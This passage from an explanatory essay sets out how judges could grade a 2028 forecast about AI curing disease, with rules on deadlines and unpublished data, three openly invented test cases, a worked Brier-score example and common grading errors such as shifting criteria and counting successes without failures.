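Two people should grade each result separately, using the number for evidence and the letter for AI's share, before comparing grades. If they disagree, a third person can decide. All the original grades should be public, because a verdict that all graders reached independently deserves more trust than a split one.

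AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small website, has a good format for presenting the verdicts. It shows each verdict with the grading rule, dated evidence with archived copies, a history of changes and the result of a blind check by two AI models. The judges could use AI for the search and for a similar check, but they should not rely on OpenAI's models to judge a forecast by OpenAI's president.

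### Late papers and missing figures

Suppose a trial's last patient finishes in March 2028, the researchers learn in April that the treatment worked, and they publish in July. The result does not count, because it was not public by the deadline. The judges need to state this rule. Metaculus, for example, assumes that a question is about what really happened unless its author says otherwise, so someone could argue that a benefit in March should count.

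A full preprint from 3 May would count, even if a journal published the paper in September. The judges should list late results in an appendix and update it in November 2028. Readers who think the deadline was too strict could then see how close Brockman came, but the verdict would stay the same.

The judges should be equally firm about company announcements without data. Relay might announce in late April 2028 that its breast cancer drug had met its endpoint, but save the figures for the large American cancer conference that usually starts around the end of May. The judges would record this as a claim without public figures. It would not count towards the forecast, even if the figures turned out to be excellent and AI's share large enough. The company would have chosen when to publish, which makes this less harsh than it may seem.

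### Three invented cases

The following cases are all invented.

**A GPT-designed antibody enters Phase 1.** In January 2028 a company publishes data showing that an antibody designed by GPT-6.2 protects mice from a dangerous virus. In February it gives the antibody to the first volunteer. Starting a trial does not count, so the grade depends on the mouse result. Two of the three specialists consider it one of the year's most important results in their field, so the answer to the weak question is yes.

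**The FDA approves a drug found with older AI.** In January 2028 the agency approves a pill whose molecule a machine-learning program proposed in 2019. Newspapers call it the first AI drug. But the company behind it published the Phase 3 results in September 2026, before Brockman spoke, so the pill does not count under any reading. If the company had published in December 2026 instead, the answer would have been yes under both the weak and middle readings, though not for OpenAI alone. Any cut-off date will produce close cases like this, and the judges should point them out.

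**AI-matched medicines bring remission in a rare disease.** Researchers recruit 60 patients with an immune disease that has no approved treatment. Software picks an existing medicine for each of 30 randomly chosen patients, and specialists choose the medicines for the other 30. After six months, 18 patients in the software group are in remission, compared with six in the other group. The difference is 40 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 63, and the researchers had said in advance that 25 points would be worthwhile.

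This satisfies the middle reading. The specialists could prescribe the same medicines, so the trial tests the software's choices directly. It doesn't satisfy the strong reading because the patients are still taking their medicines. The software was a charity's knowledge graph, and an OpenAI model only summarised papers for it, so OpenAI gets a D and no credit.

| Invented case | Evidence | AI's share | Weak | Middle | Strong | For OpenAI alone |
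|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibody enters Phase 1 | 4 | B | Yes | No | No | Weak only |
| Older AI drug wins approval | 8 | B | No | No | No | None |
| Matched medicines bring remission | 6 | B | Yes | Yes | No | None |

### Scoring a forecast with the Brier score

A verdict of yes or no doesn't take account of how confident a forecaster was. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does. For N forecasts it is

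(1/N) × Σ(f − o)²,

where f is the chance the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

The estimates for AI from any developer would score as follows:

| Reading | Estimated chance | Score if the answer is yes | Score if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
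| Middle | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Strong | 1% | 0.9801 | 0.0001 |

If the weak and middle answers are yes and the strong answer is no, the average is about 0.05. If only the weak answer is yes, it is about 0.12. Both are much better than 0.25, mainly because two of the questions were easy. The middle question is therefore the most useful one for comparing forecasters.

Forecasters can expect the best score if they say what they believe. Someone who thinks an event has a 60 per cent chance, and says so, expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If the same person claims to be 90 per cent sure, the expected score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse.

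The judges can't score Brockman because he gave no probability. The "I think" in the forecast TechSpot quoted could mean 55 per cent or 95 per cent. If the middle answer is no, his score would be about 0.30 at 55 per cent and 0.90 at 95 per cent. If the judges chose a number for him, the score would mostly measure their guess, so they should ask him for one when they send OpenAI the rules.

A single forecast shows little about a person's judgement, even if it includes a probability. Events that someone correctly rates at 60 per cent should fail to happen four times in ten. To find out whether Brockman is a good forecaster, the judges would need dozens of his forecasts, each with a probability.

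### Common errors

People often change the criteria for judging a forecast without noticing. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and both of its AI checkers agreed. But Hinton predicted that AI would be better at the work, and the number of jobs doesn't measure that. The checkers didn't prevent this mistake, because a checker that applies the same wrong rule will probably reach the same wrong verdict. Brockman's supporters could make the opposite mistake in 2028 by counting a faster search for drug candidates as a cure.

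Another error is to count successes without failures. In a single trial, a useless treatment has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help by a statistically significant margin. If researchers tested 20 useless AI tools, the chance that at least one would appear to work would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40 per cent. This matters for the middle question because one good trial is enough for a yes. The judges should report how many trials they found, how many failed and how many never published a result, so that readers can see whether a yes is based on, say, one success in 20 trials.

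Many people will also credit AI with ordinary progress. The FDA will approve about 75 new medicines during the forecast window if it keeps to its usual rate. By 2028 the makers of nearly all of them will have used AI for something, even if only to draft documents. Most of these medicines should not count under the letter grades, but it is harder to separate AI's effect from a general improvement in health. The death rate from cancer in the United States has fallen since the early 1990s, largely because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier and treatments have improved. Another fall in 2027 would not by itself be evidence that Brockman was right.
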